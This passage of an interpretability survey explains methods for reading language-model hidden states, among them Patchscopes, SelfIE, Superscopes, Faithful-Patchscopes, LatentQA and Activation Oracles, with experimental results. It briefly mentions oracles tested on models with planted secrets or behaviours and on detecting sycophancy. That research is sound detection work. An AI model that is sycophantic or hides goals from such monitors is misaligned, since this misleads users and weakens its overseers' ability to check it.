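DecoderLens works only on models with a separate encoder and decoder, which most current language models lack. A researcher can instead use a whole language model as the decoder. They take a hidden state from one prompt, insert it into a second prompt that calls for a description, and let the model continue the text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presented this as a general framework, and at about the same time *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a version for chat models. Neither method requires any training.

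### Moving a state into another prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model's hidden state holds at the word "States" in a sentence about the United States. A Patchscope, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues call one such setup, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state h at the chosen position, after layer ℓ.
2. Optionally, transform the state with a function f.
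3. Run the model on an inspection prompt, such as "The largest city in x", as far as layer ℓ*.
4. Replace the state at "x" with f(h), run the remaining layers and let the model generate text.

The insertion layer ℓ* need not be the same as the source layer ℓ, and the two runs can even use different models. Attention heads in the later layers read the inserted vector like any other state and carry its content to the end of the prompt. Nothing else from the source prompt enters the second run. If the model then writes "New York City", the answer must come from the inserted state, information stored in the model's weights, or both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information, so the method shows what those layers can produce from the state, which may be more than the state contains.

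The logit lens is the special case in which the insertion layer is the last layer, L. No attention steps remain, so the model only normalizes the inserted vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

softmax(W_U norm(f(h)))

If f leaves the state unchanged, this is the logit lens. If f multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, this is the tuned lens. In both cases, the wording of the inspection prompt doesn't affect the next token, because no information can pass from the other positions to the inserted state. If the state is inserted at an earlier layer, the prompt and the later layers both affect the answer.

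SelfIE has the model summarize a hidden state as if it were a message. In the standard setup, Llama 2 70B Chat receives a user message made up of five placeholder tokens, and its reply is already started with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen, Vondrick and Mao replace all five placeholders with copies of the same state. They insert the copies at layer 3, whichever layer the state came from, because they hypothesize that the residual stream gives all layers a common representation. Belrose and colleagues measured drift between layers, which suggests that the hypothesis is only approximately true.

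SelfIE also scores how much each word of the description depends on the inserted state. A model that has just written "Mount Everest" may add "is a popular tourist attraction" because such phrases often follow the name. A word's relevancy score is its probability with the state inserted minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. In a made-up example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.60 with the state and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.59. The word "attraction" might have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.68, for a score of 0.02.

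A high score shows that inserting the state made the word more likely, but the state need not have contained the fact. Inserting a state that represents only the question of what Colombia's capital is would still raise the probability of "Bogotá".

### The experiments of 2024

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested whether a middle state is enough to recover the model's next-token prediction. Their inspection prompt repeated a few random tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". They replaced the state at the question mark with each middle state, at the layer it came from, and checked whether the top token matched the model's actual prediction on the source prompt.

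On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method beat both the logit lens and a tuned lens from layer 10 onward, by up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers every method did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Five other random sets of example tokens gave similar results. Replacing the examples with padding generally made the results worse, so the examples help.

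The comparison used a simple version of the tuned lens, fitted by linear regression on 10,000 examples. The Patchscope also benefited from the model's later layers, which can finish a prediction that the state does not yet contain. But those layers could no longer attend to the source prompt, so the result suggests that a single middle state often holds most of what the model needs from the earlier text to predict the next token.

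The second experiment extracted facts about a subject from the state at its name. The team compared GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a linear probe on 12 kinds of fact, using 1,453 examples. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six kinds and significantly less accurate on one, the category of an object. These are some of the results, averaged over source layers:

| Fact | Probe | Patchscope |
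|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Head of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Outside color of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had little to learn from, and a probe cannot predict a currency that is missing from its training data. The team had also kept only facts that GPT-J could already complete when given the subject's name, so a state that merely identifies the country is enough for GPT-J to supply the currency itself. Li and colleagues later found that a model given only the text answered such questions just as well, which supports this explanation.

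SelfIE's main quantitative test avoids this problem by using facts that appear only in the source prompt. Chen, Vondrick and Mao generated passages from text-based games, which describe a series of actions and the resulting condition of various objects. They inserted the hidden state from the last mention of an object and had the model choose between the object's true condition and a false one. The model chose correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, and did better with states from later layers. Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60 to 80 percent of the information, which overstates the result because guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. But the model could not have known the answers from its training, so the inserted states must have supplied some information.

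Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a Patchscope to repair reasoning errors. Vicuna 13B, a chat model, often answered two questions correctly when asked separately but failed when one prompt combined them, as in "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The team took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". The model then answered 50 percent of the prompts correctly, compared with 19.57 percent under ordinary generation and 35.71 percent with "Let's think step by step" added.

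The evaluation used only 46 prompts, and the model had just 20 tokens to answer, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also had to know where to divide each question. They present the result as a proof of concept. In the repaired cases, the model could use the state at the end of the description as if it stood for Microsoft, so it probably failed originally because it didn't connect the two steps.

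### The inspection prompt and the insertion layer

Different prompts can bring out different information from the same vector. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2B. One direction was active on words beginning with "Char". When they asked for the meaning of the inserted word, the model gave definitions that fit "charity" and "charming" but didn't reveal the spelling pattern. Asking it to repeat the word exactly as written did reveal the pattern to some extent.

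Where a state is inserted in the prompt also matters. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* describes a 2026 experiment that moved states from written-out reasoning into a prompt for a direct answer. Inserting them at the last position consistently changed the answer's probability the most.

The choice of insertion layer can change what the model describes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". They replaced "x" with states from the last token of a name, inserting each state at the layer it came from. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described a country in the United Kingdom when given states from the first two layers, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. This fits the idea that the model gradually combines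 the last word with the words before it.

For "Paris Hilton", the model described a type of pasta, then a hotel chain, and then, at layers 5 and 6, the socialite. At layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 "x is a placeholder". The state still represented Paris Hilton, but when a researcher inserts a state at layer 10, the layers below have already processed the letter "x", and the model can attend to those earlier states as it generates each word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

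Because the source and insertion layers changed together, a difference between two descriptions could come from either. In the experiment on facts, the team separated their effects by varying one layer while holding the other fixed, and found that inserting at early and middle layers worked best. In the repair experiment, the best insertion layers were 6 to 16. By the later layers, the model has probably already processed "CEO of" and copied the result forward, so the company is inserted too late.

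### One success among many attempts

In both experiments, the researchers counted a success if at least one of many attempts gave the right answer. They tried every insertion layer for the facts and every pair of source and insertion layers for the repairs, which is 1,600 pairs in a 40-layer model such as Vicuna 13B.

This rule can produce a high success rate even if each attempt rarely succeeds by luck. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the answer by luck, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand and 1,600 attempts, that chance is about 80 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but the success rate alone is not enough to determine how much smaller.

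In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) used 500 prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the unstated intermediate step is Plato. They inserted the state from every layer and position into Llama 3.1 8B and generated ten descriptions of each. The untrained method named the intermediate person or thing at least once for 56.4 percent of the prompts. However, among the prompts on which both it and a trained version succeeded, only 0.38 percent of its descriptions contained the name.

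A low share is partly expected, because states before the word "Republic" cannot identify Plato. But a researcher who does not already know the answer has to pick one description out of thousands. A useful control would count how often "Plato" appears when the states come from unrelated prompts.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the scale of the vector

During training, the fourth layer of a model receives only states that the first three layers have built. A state from layer 40 may represent the same concepts with different directions, and it may hold a nearly finished prediction where the fourth layer normally gets information about a word and its neighbors. In the Mars example, the later layers turn every state by 90 degrees. If the middle state for Mars were inserted after that turn, without correcting for the turn, the model would treat it as "red". Barez and colleagues warn that a model may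 pick up the most prominent content of an inserted state while distorting or losing the rest.

The length of the inserted vector also matters, even though each layer normalizes its input. Making the vector ten times longer leaves the next layer's update almost unchanged, but the layer adds that update to the longer vector. Suppose the inserted vector has length 1 and the update has length 2, at right angles to it. The inserted vector then makes up 20 percent of the squared length of the sum. If it has length 10 instead, it makes up 96 percent. The updates can therefore overwhelm a short vector but change a long one very little as it passes through the layers.

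This may explain what Kharlapenko and colleagues observed. At low scales the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, and at high scales it gave empty ones that would fit almost any phrase. The best scale differed between vectors. The team looked for signs of a good scale that don't require knowing the answer, such as how concentrated the probabilities for the explanation's first word are. This concentration often peaked locally at scales of 30 to 50, frequently near the scale that gave the best explanation. But it was usually highest at lower scales, so it was not reliable by itself.

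Bad readings are hard to recognize because they are as fluent as good ones. In an example Pepper and colleagues chose for its clarity, the vector was active on code that responds to events, such as a mouse click. At scales of 1, 2 and 3, the plain method described it as a small hill, a device that detects and reports events, and a formal meeting. When a model wrote texts to fit each description, the vector was active on 0, 17 and 3 percent of them, respectively.

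The same study offers evidence that the inserted vectors are poorly suited to the receiving layer. The researchers kept the model frozen and trained a small adapter that multiplies each vector by a number and adds a constant vector. On one set of vectors with known labels, the average loss was 4.83 with no adapter and 4.54 with only the multiplier. Adding the constant vector lowered the loss to 1.79, about 85 percent of the improvement from the best adapter.

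A single constant shift therefore makes the vectors far easier for the model to describe. The constant helps partly by correcting a mismatch and partly by indicating what kind of answer the researchers want. When they inserted the constant alone, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Another remedy is to fine-tune the reader. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly outperforms the untrained methods.

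### Amplifying weak vectors

*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) addresses the problem of scale by multiplying a vector by a number α before inserting it, which requires no training. The paper focuses mainly on the output of a single feed-forward step, which Patchscopes could rarely describe. Jacobi and Niv suggest that the features in such an output are too weak for the model to detect.

For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the feed-forward output of layer 5 gave "Chemical Compound" at α = 3, "Rock band" at α = 9 and "Band from California" at α = 12. Amplification also helped with some full hidden states. The layer 4 state at the end of "Alexander the Great" gave "Barack Obama" without amplification and "Ancient Greek king" at α = 3. Without amplification, the right description first appeared at layer 6.

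Multiplying a vector by a number adds no information, since the direction stays the same. The three readings of the "Red Hot Chili Peppers" vector differ only because the later layers processed it differently. A failed reading at one scale is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. But someone who did not know the band would have no obvious reason to prefer "Rock band" to "Chemical Compound".

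Jacobi and Niv choose the multiplier automatically, using a score for how similar two texts are in meaning, and count a reading as successful if it scores above 0.3. The score requires a reference text, so this works best when the researcher already has some idea of the answer. Superscopes also makes several attempts to read each vector, while Patchscopes makes one, and the examples come from a small set of famous names and titles. The results show that amplification can uncover a correct description, but not how often a reading at an untested multiplier would be right. Jacobi and Niv note that too large a multiplier distorts the result.

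### A purple broccoli described as green

Even with a suitable prompt, layer and scale, the model's own expectations can still influence its answer. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where those expectations conflict with the inserted state in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. Their source prompts described an object in an unusual color, such as "Here is a purple broccoli". When they inserted the hidden states at "broccoli" into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", the model tended to answer "green".

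For each object, the team found the two colors that appear with it most often in a large collection of text. The source prompt always used the second most common one. They tested three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over both orders of the two colors. They measured faithfulness as the share of answers that gave the color in the source prompt.

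Without other information, each model strongly preferred the usual color for some objects and had no such preference for others. Faithfulness was lower for the first group in all four models, by 11.84 to 28.47 percent (18.84 percent on average). These preferences partly reflect word frequencies. In Llama 3.2 1B, each increase of one standard deviation in the frequency gap between the two colors multiplied the odds of a preference by about nine. But the gap was only a modest predictor for individual objects, with a score of 0.62 where 0.5 is chance.

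If the state at "broccoli" contained no information about purple, "green" would be a faithful answer. To reduce this risk, Gong and colleagues chose the layer for each model partly with the logit lens, favoring layers where the states raised the score of the source color relative to the object's usual color. They averaged over all objects, and a high average does not guarantee that every state contained information about the source color.

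### Subtracting the model's expectations

The team's correction runs a second prompt in which the object's name replaces the inserted state: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The logits from this unpatched prompt represent what the model expects without the source prompt. The corrected logits are

(1 + α) × patched logits − α × unpatched logits

where α sets the strength of the correction. (In Superscopes, α multiplies the vector itself.) With α = 1, a made-up state that gives green 4.0 and purple 3.5 changes the answer, because the unpatched prompt gives purple only 1.0. A state that gives purple 2.0 doesn't change the answer until α is larger:

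| Patched logits (green, purple) | Unpatched logits (green, purple) | α | Corrected logits (green, purple) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.5 | 4.0, 1.0 | 1 | 4.0, 6.0 | Purple |
| 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 1.0 | 1 | 4.0, 3.0 | Green |
| 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 1.0 | 3 | 4.0, 5.0 | Purple |

If g is green's lead over purple in the patched logits and u is its lead in the unpatched logits, the corrected lead is g + α(g − u). If inserting the state reduces green's lead even slightly (g < u), a large enough α will make purple win. Purple overtakes green when α exceeds g/(u − g), which is 0.2 for the state in the first row and 2 for the state in the other two rows.

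The correction greatly increased the share of answers that gave the source color. Besides the question with two options, the team tested an open version, in which the model completed a sentence after seeing examples of other objects. These are the results for strongly associated objects:

| Model | Two options, original | Two options, corrected | Open, original | Open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
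| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

The paper gives the largest relative gain as 33 percent, but that figure matches Llama 3 8B's rise in percentage points, from 23.4 to 56.4. In relative terms, the rate more than doubled. Llama 2 7B stayed near chance on the two-option question.

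The correction also helped in most tests on gender, age, and nationality or religion. It generally did better than fine-tuning, steering, or instructing the model to use only the context, although the instruction worked better for two models on the open gender questions. For descriptions longer than one token, the results were more stable when both prompts continued with the same corrected words. If each prompt continued with its own words, the texts diverged, and the subtraction also removed differences unrelated to the inserted state.

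All of these tests give the correction an advantage, because the source prompt always gave the less expected answer. Subtracting the model's expectations pushes it toward that answer whether or not the state contains it. Suppose the made-up state with logits of 4.0 and 2.0 came from a prompt about ordinary green broccoli. Green's lead might have shrunk from 3 to 2 only because an inserted vector identifies the vegetable less clearly than the written word does. At α = 3, the correction would still change the answer to purple. Gong and colleagues tested values of α up to 4.

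Running the same procedure on source prompts that say "green broccoli", or that mention no color, would show how often this happens. Replacing the written word in the second run with the state of "broccoli" from a neutral sentence could also provide a closer baseline. Both runs would then contain an inserted vector, so the subtraction would cancel more of the effect of the insertion.

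## Trained readers and whose knowledge they report

Patchscopes and SelfIE rely on a model that never learned to describe an inserted state. Researchers can instead train the reader by fine-tuning a copy of the subject model on hidden states paired with questions whose answers they already know. Training makes the reader's answers clearer and more often correct, but the reader, like an untrained one, can still answer from its own knowledge instead of the inserted state.

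### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They first needed hidden states whose content they knew. As Barez and colleagues describe, they had a commercial language model write instructions that give an assistant some trait, along with questions and answers about it. An instruction might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and a question might ask about its tone. The subject model processes a conversation under the instruction, and the researchers insert its hidden states from one layer, H, into the reader's first layer. Training then lowers the loss

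−[log p(a₁ | H, q) + log p(a₂ | H, q, a₁) + …]

where q is the question and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. The loss falls whenever the correct answer becomes more likely, whether the reader finds it in H or infers it from the question.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They combined 64,000 LatentQA questions with 336,000 yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, about properties such as a review's sentiment or a verb's tense. In the other 600,000 examples, the reader had to predict the text just before or after the inserted states. These examples needed no labels, but predicting earlier text also trained the reader to reconstruct the subject model's input.

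They insert each state v at a placeholder token after the reader's second layer. They rescale v to the length of the placeholder's own state h and add the two:

h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the reader adds to h a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. LatentQA instead replaces h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the states at the placeholders grew 20-fold during training when they inserted v after the first layer, and 100,000-fold when they inserted it after the second.

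Training such a reader, called an Activation Oracle, took about 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The oracles could answer yes/no questions from seven datasets not used in training, whereas untrained models scored near chance. On four tests with planted secrets or behaviors, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that uses a model's internals. The full training mixture gave the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. However, the oracles often guess wrong, and they tend to answer even when they have little information.

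Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the guessing to the LatentQA data. They argue that many of its answers are hard to recover from the hidden states, so training on them may reward made-up but plausible answers. To create replacement data, they have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be unanswerable from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's hidden states.

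Switching to this dataset raised the score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Three further changes, including using states from several layers and a stronger insertion, raised it to 0.435. The new oracles still often invent details, but asking several times helps. On a test with secret words, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in only 19 percent of cases, they were right 94 percent of the time.

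All of these readers depend on labels or text that the researchers already have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this keeps the training data narrow. The reader has to generalize from known content to the unknown content that researchers want to read.

### Questions that the text can answer

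In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a trained reader did no better on average than a model given only the text. The test covered six kinds of fact from earlier papers. A typical item takes the states from a fragment about the iPhone 4s and asks which company developed it. The team trained a LatentQA reader with the original code and got results consistent with the original paper. (*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports failing to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint.)

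These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from a further experiment, described below:

| Fact | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Model given the text | Model given reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
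| Maker of a product | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

The trained reader did significantly better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on food. On Ministral 8B, the trained reader averaged 61 percent, Patchscopes 27 and the text-only model 68. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. The Patchscopes average for Llama rose from 38 to 49 percent when the team ran the same evaluation one prompt after another instead of in parallel on several GPUs.

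This comparison doesn't show how the trained reader gets its answers. It might recover the words of the prompt from the hidden states and then answer as any model would. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce each passage from its layer 15 states. They then applied this copy to the fact questions, which were not in its training data.

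It reproduced the prompts almost word for word when given the states at all positions. It scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. When given only the last state, it usually kept the structure but lost the details. For example, one version trained on single states turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

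The team gave the full reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama model. The average was again 64 percent (last column of the table). The trained reader could therefore get its whole score by reconstructing the prompt. These six tests cannot rule that out, though the experiment doesn't show that the reader works this way. The tests measure whether the hidden states preserve the prompt, and at layer 15 the hidden states clearly do.

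### Different facts in the subject model and the reader

Li and colleagues used invented people to separate the subject model's knowledge from the readers'. The subject model learned about 72 people from 500 biographies and interviews per person, which the readers never saw. They then took the subject model's hidden states on the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the readers for that person's country, food, drink, music, sport and board game.

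The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes, which made him a Frenchman who likes skiing. In the third, both names and attributes are fantasy words, such as the dish "Braiseroast". These are the average percentages of correct answers over the six attributes for Llama:

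| Attributes | Model given the text | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Fantasy words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first version, the trained reader named the right country 72 percent of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. On the shuffled version, its accuracy for countries fell to 3 percent, which suggests that its earlier lead did not come from privileged information. Part of that lead came from reply length, because the evaluation counted only the first 20 tokens and the text-only model tended to write long replies.

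Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled version, mostly on sports (24 percent) and board games (27 percent). As in the earlier experiments, a success means at least one correct answer among many attempts. Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama model the same number of times without any hidden states, and it scored 19 percent on both. Most of the apparent success therefore requires no information from the subject model.

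The team also scored the readers' answers about the shuffled subject model against the original attributes. By this standard, the trained reader got the country right 94 percent of the time, answering "Pakistan", for example, where the subject model had learned "France". Li and colleagues conclude that the reader was using its own knowledge. But the subject model had also learned ordinary associations between names and countries before the fine-tuning, so its hidden states may have carried those associations. Either way, the reader did not report what the subject model had learned about the person.

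The zeros on the fantasy version are not conclusive. When the team prompted the subject model directly, it recalled between 50 and 92 percent of the facts, depending on the attribute. But nothing in "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" requires the model to retrieve the person's favorite dish, so the dish may be stored in its weights but absent from the hidden state. A reader would also have to spell out "Braiseroast", a word that was not in its training data.

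A follow-up addressed both problems. The team invented 200 people, with at most 10 possible values per attribute, and taught the reader facts about 160 of them. On the other 40, the trained reader averaged 24 percent accuracy and Patchscopes 35 percent. A linear probe on the subject model's states averaged 25 percent, so the states contain at most some of the information.

The team then replaced the subject model with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the invented world. A faithful reader should fail in this test, but the trained reader averaged 27 percent and Patchscopes 37 percent. With so few possible values, a reader that has learned the list can score well by guessing, and it can also recall people whose names it has learned. The trained reader had no visible advantage when the subject model had been trained on the invented world.

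The results clearly show that the older benchmarks cannot establish that a reader conveys privileged information. They show only that two of the methods failed to extract facts that 8-billion-parameter models had learned, using a prompt that may not have led the models to recall those facts.

### A second attempt with Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with 100 invented people and shuffled real-world attributes. They trained each oracle on the original model's states and applied it to a copy of the model that had learned these people's biographies. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent for untrained readers to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 percent, but the choice of training data made no clear difference.

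Many values in this dataset belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so a blind guess would be right about 3 to 5 percent of the time. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, and the oracles seem to recover some facts that neither the prompt nor the reader supplied. The test would have been stronger if the oracles had also read the same names in a model that never learned the biographies. That would show how much of the 14 percent comes from guesses that are better than blind.

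Low accuracy may also be due to the subject models. They answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but their accuracy fell to near chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may not represent these facts robustly.

Bauer and colleagues compared how well oracles and text-only models explain why a model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The original oracle for Qwen3 8B averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given one hidden state and 2.10 when given the states of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3 8B itself when given the full text.

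The text-only model in that comparison had no special training. Early in the project, the team also trained a text-only model on the same objective as the oracle, and it performed about as well, but they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. The result would make sense, because a copy of the subject model that reads the same text can compute the same hidden states. If it holds, an oracle could still show what a particular state contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a trained text-only model.

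Their test suite checks directly for this problem. The oracle receives hidden states from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and the test scores whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the tokens at those positions would give the same answer each time.

### Does a model explain itself best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. The researchers keep the model being explained (the subject model) fixed and fine-tune several explainer models on the same questions about it. They treat an explainer that starts as a copy of the subject model as explaining itself, although after fine-tuning it is no longer quite the same model.

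In the first task, the explainer receives a direction from a sparse autoencoder and describes which inputs activate it. The subject model is Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scores each description against an existing label. The second column of figures shows results for ordinary hidden states, which the explainers had not seen in training. For these, another model uses the description to predict where in a text the state's direction will be active, and the score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

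| Explainer | Autoencoder features | Ordinary hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
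| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy beats Qwen and the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, especially on ordinary hidden states. Even the untrained SelfIE method, which uses the subject model itself, does better on those states than a trained Qwen. But Llama 3 8B, a separately released model, does as well as the copy. Its hidden states are 97 percent similar to the subject model's on the paper's measure, compared with about 0 for Qwen's. Fitting the larger Llama's projection to the subject model's states in advance nearly triples its score on ordinary states.

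The advantage in this task therefore seems to come from using the same directions for the same concepts. A closely related model also has this advantage. With Gemma 2 9B as the subject, the copy scored 43 percent and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 57 percent.

The second task concerns patching. The explainer sees a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. It also receives a hidden state from a matching prompt about Rome, and has to predict whether inserting that state at a given place would change the subject model's answer, and to what. The researchers also trained explainers without the inserted state. These are the percentages of exactly correct predictions:

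| Subject model | Explained by a copy | By a copy that never gets the state | By the other model, with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Each model's own copy explains it best, but removing the hidden state lowers the copy's score by only 3 to 4 points. Even without the state, the copy scores higher than the other model does with it. Most of the copy's advantage must therefore come from something else, probably its tendency to answer the prompt as the subject model does.

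The third task uses no inserted state. The explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and predicts what the subject model would answer without the hint. When the subject was Qwen, a trained copy of Qwen was right 83.4 percent of the time and a trained Llama 58.1 percent. When the subject was Llama, a trained copy of Llama was right 63.8 percent of the time and a trained Qwen 56.7 percent. An untrained Qwen was right 8.9 percent of the time, so the explainer needs training to do this task.

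These results support a modest kind of self-knowledge that doesn't require a model to observe its own processing. A copy can interpret the subject model's vectors with little training, and it can predict the subject model's behavior because the two behave similarly. With only 0.8 percent of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores on the first task. The results are compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, since a reader can use the right directions and still fill in facts from its own memory.

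### Readers from another model family

A reader from a different model family would make it easier to tell whose knowledge an answer reflects, because the two models would behave less alike. It could also let a small model read a large one. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's hidden states. It averaged about 8 percent accuracy across the six kinds of fact, compared with 64 percent for a Llama reader, and got none of the currencies right.

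Ministral gave fluent but wrong answers, such as saying that paella came from Japan when given Llama's states from a text about the dish and the Balearic Islands. It did reasonably well on questions like those in its LatentQA training, so it had learned something about Llama's states, but what it learned did not carry over to new questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have fixed this.

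*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) suggests that it can. Its reader has an adapter, a small network that converts one hidden state from the subject model into a series of vectors for the reader's input. The researchers first train only the adapter, on about 469,000 texts, until the reader can reproduce each text from its hidden state. They then train the adapter and part of the reader on 950,000 questions and answers.

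When the subject was Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama reader scored 0.286 and a reader using the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 0.274 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was wider on factual questions, where they scored 0.295 and 0.265. When the subject was Qwen3 4B, the researchers reused a reader trained on Llama's states and fitted only a new adapter. This reader scored 0.260, slightly above the 0.254 of a reader trained fully on Qwen.

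A model can therefore read hidden states from a different model family, as long as something translates between their coordinates. But the questions are about the input text, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, and the first training stage explicitly teaches text reconstruction. The study shows that information about the input can cross between families, but it doesn't test whether facts that only the subject model has learned can also cross.

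### Rewording the question

The answer can depend on how the researcher words the question, even when the hidden states stay the same. Li and colleagues reworded each of their fact questions in four ways without changing its meaning. On average, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points for the trained reader and 1.4 points for Patchscopes, but individual cases varied far more. One rewording of the question about where a food comes from cut accuracy by as much as 60 percent.

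In one example, the trained reader received hidden states from a phrase about the back of New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. It named the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "official currency", but correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit". A researcher who had tried only the first wording might have concluded that the states did not identify the currency.

Leading questions had a larger effect. When the prompt tentatively suggested the forint, the reader corrected it to the New Zealand dollar, but when the prompt stated that the currency must be the shekel, the reader agreed. Li and colleagues saw this agreement more often with less familiar subjects, where the reader has less knowledge that could contradict the suggestion.

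Untrained readers have the same weakness. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* averaged the hidden states of a scientific document and inserted the result into Qwen3 4B. The model replied that the document was empty when asked for its topic, but it produced words related to the topic from the same vector when continuing a text that began "The following is a scientific abstract".

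An oracle's yes/no answers can also miss differences that show up in its scores for each answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the states contain. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from ordinary replies, reaching 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

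## Natural language autoencoders: checking a description by reconstruction

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to train a reader that doesn't require questions with known answers. One copy of the subject model describes a hidden state in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain information about the state. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then restores it. In an NLA, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of text.

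### From a state to text and back

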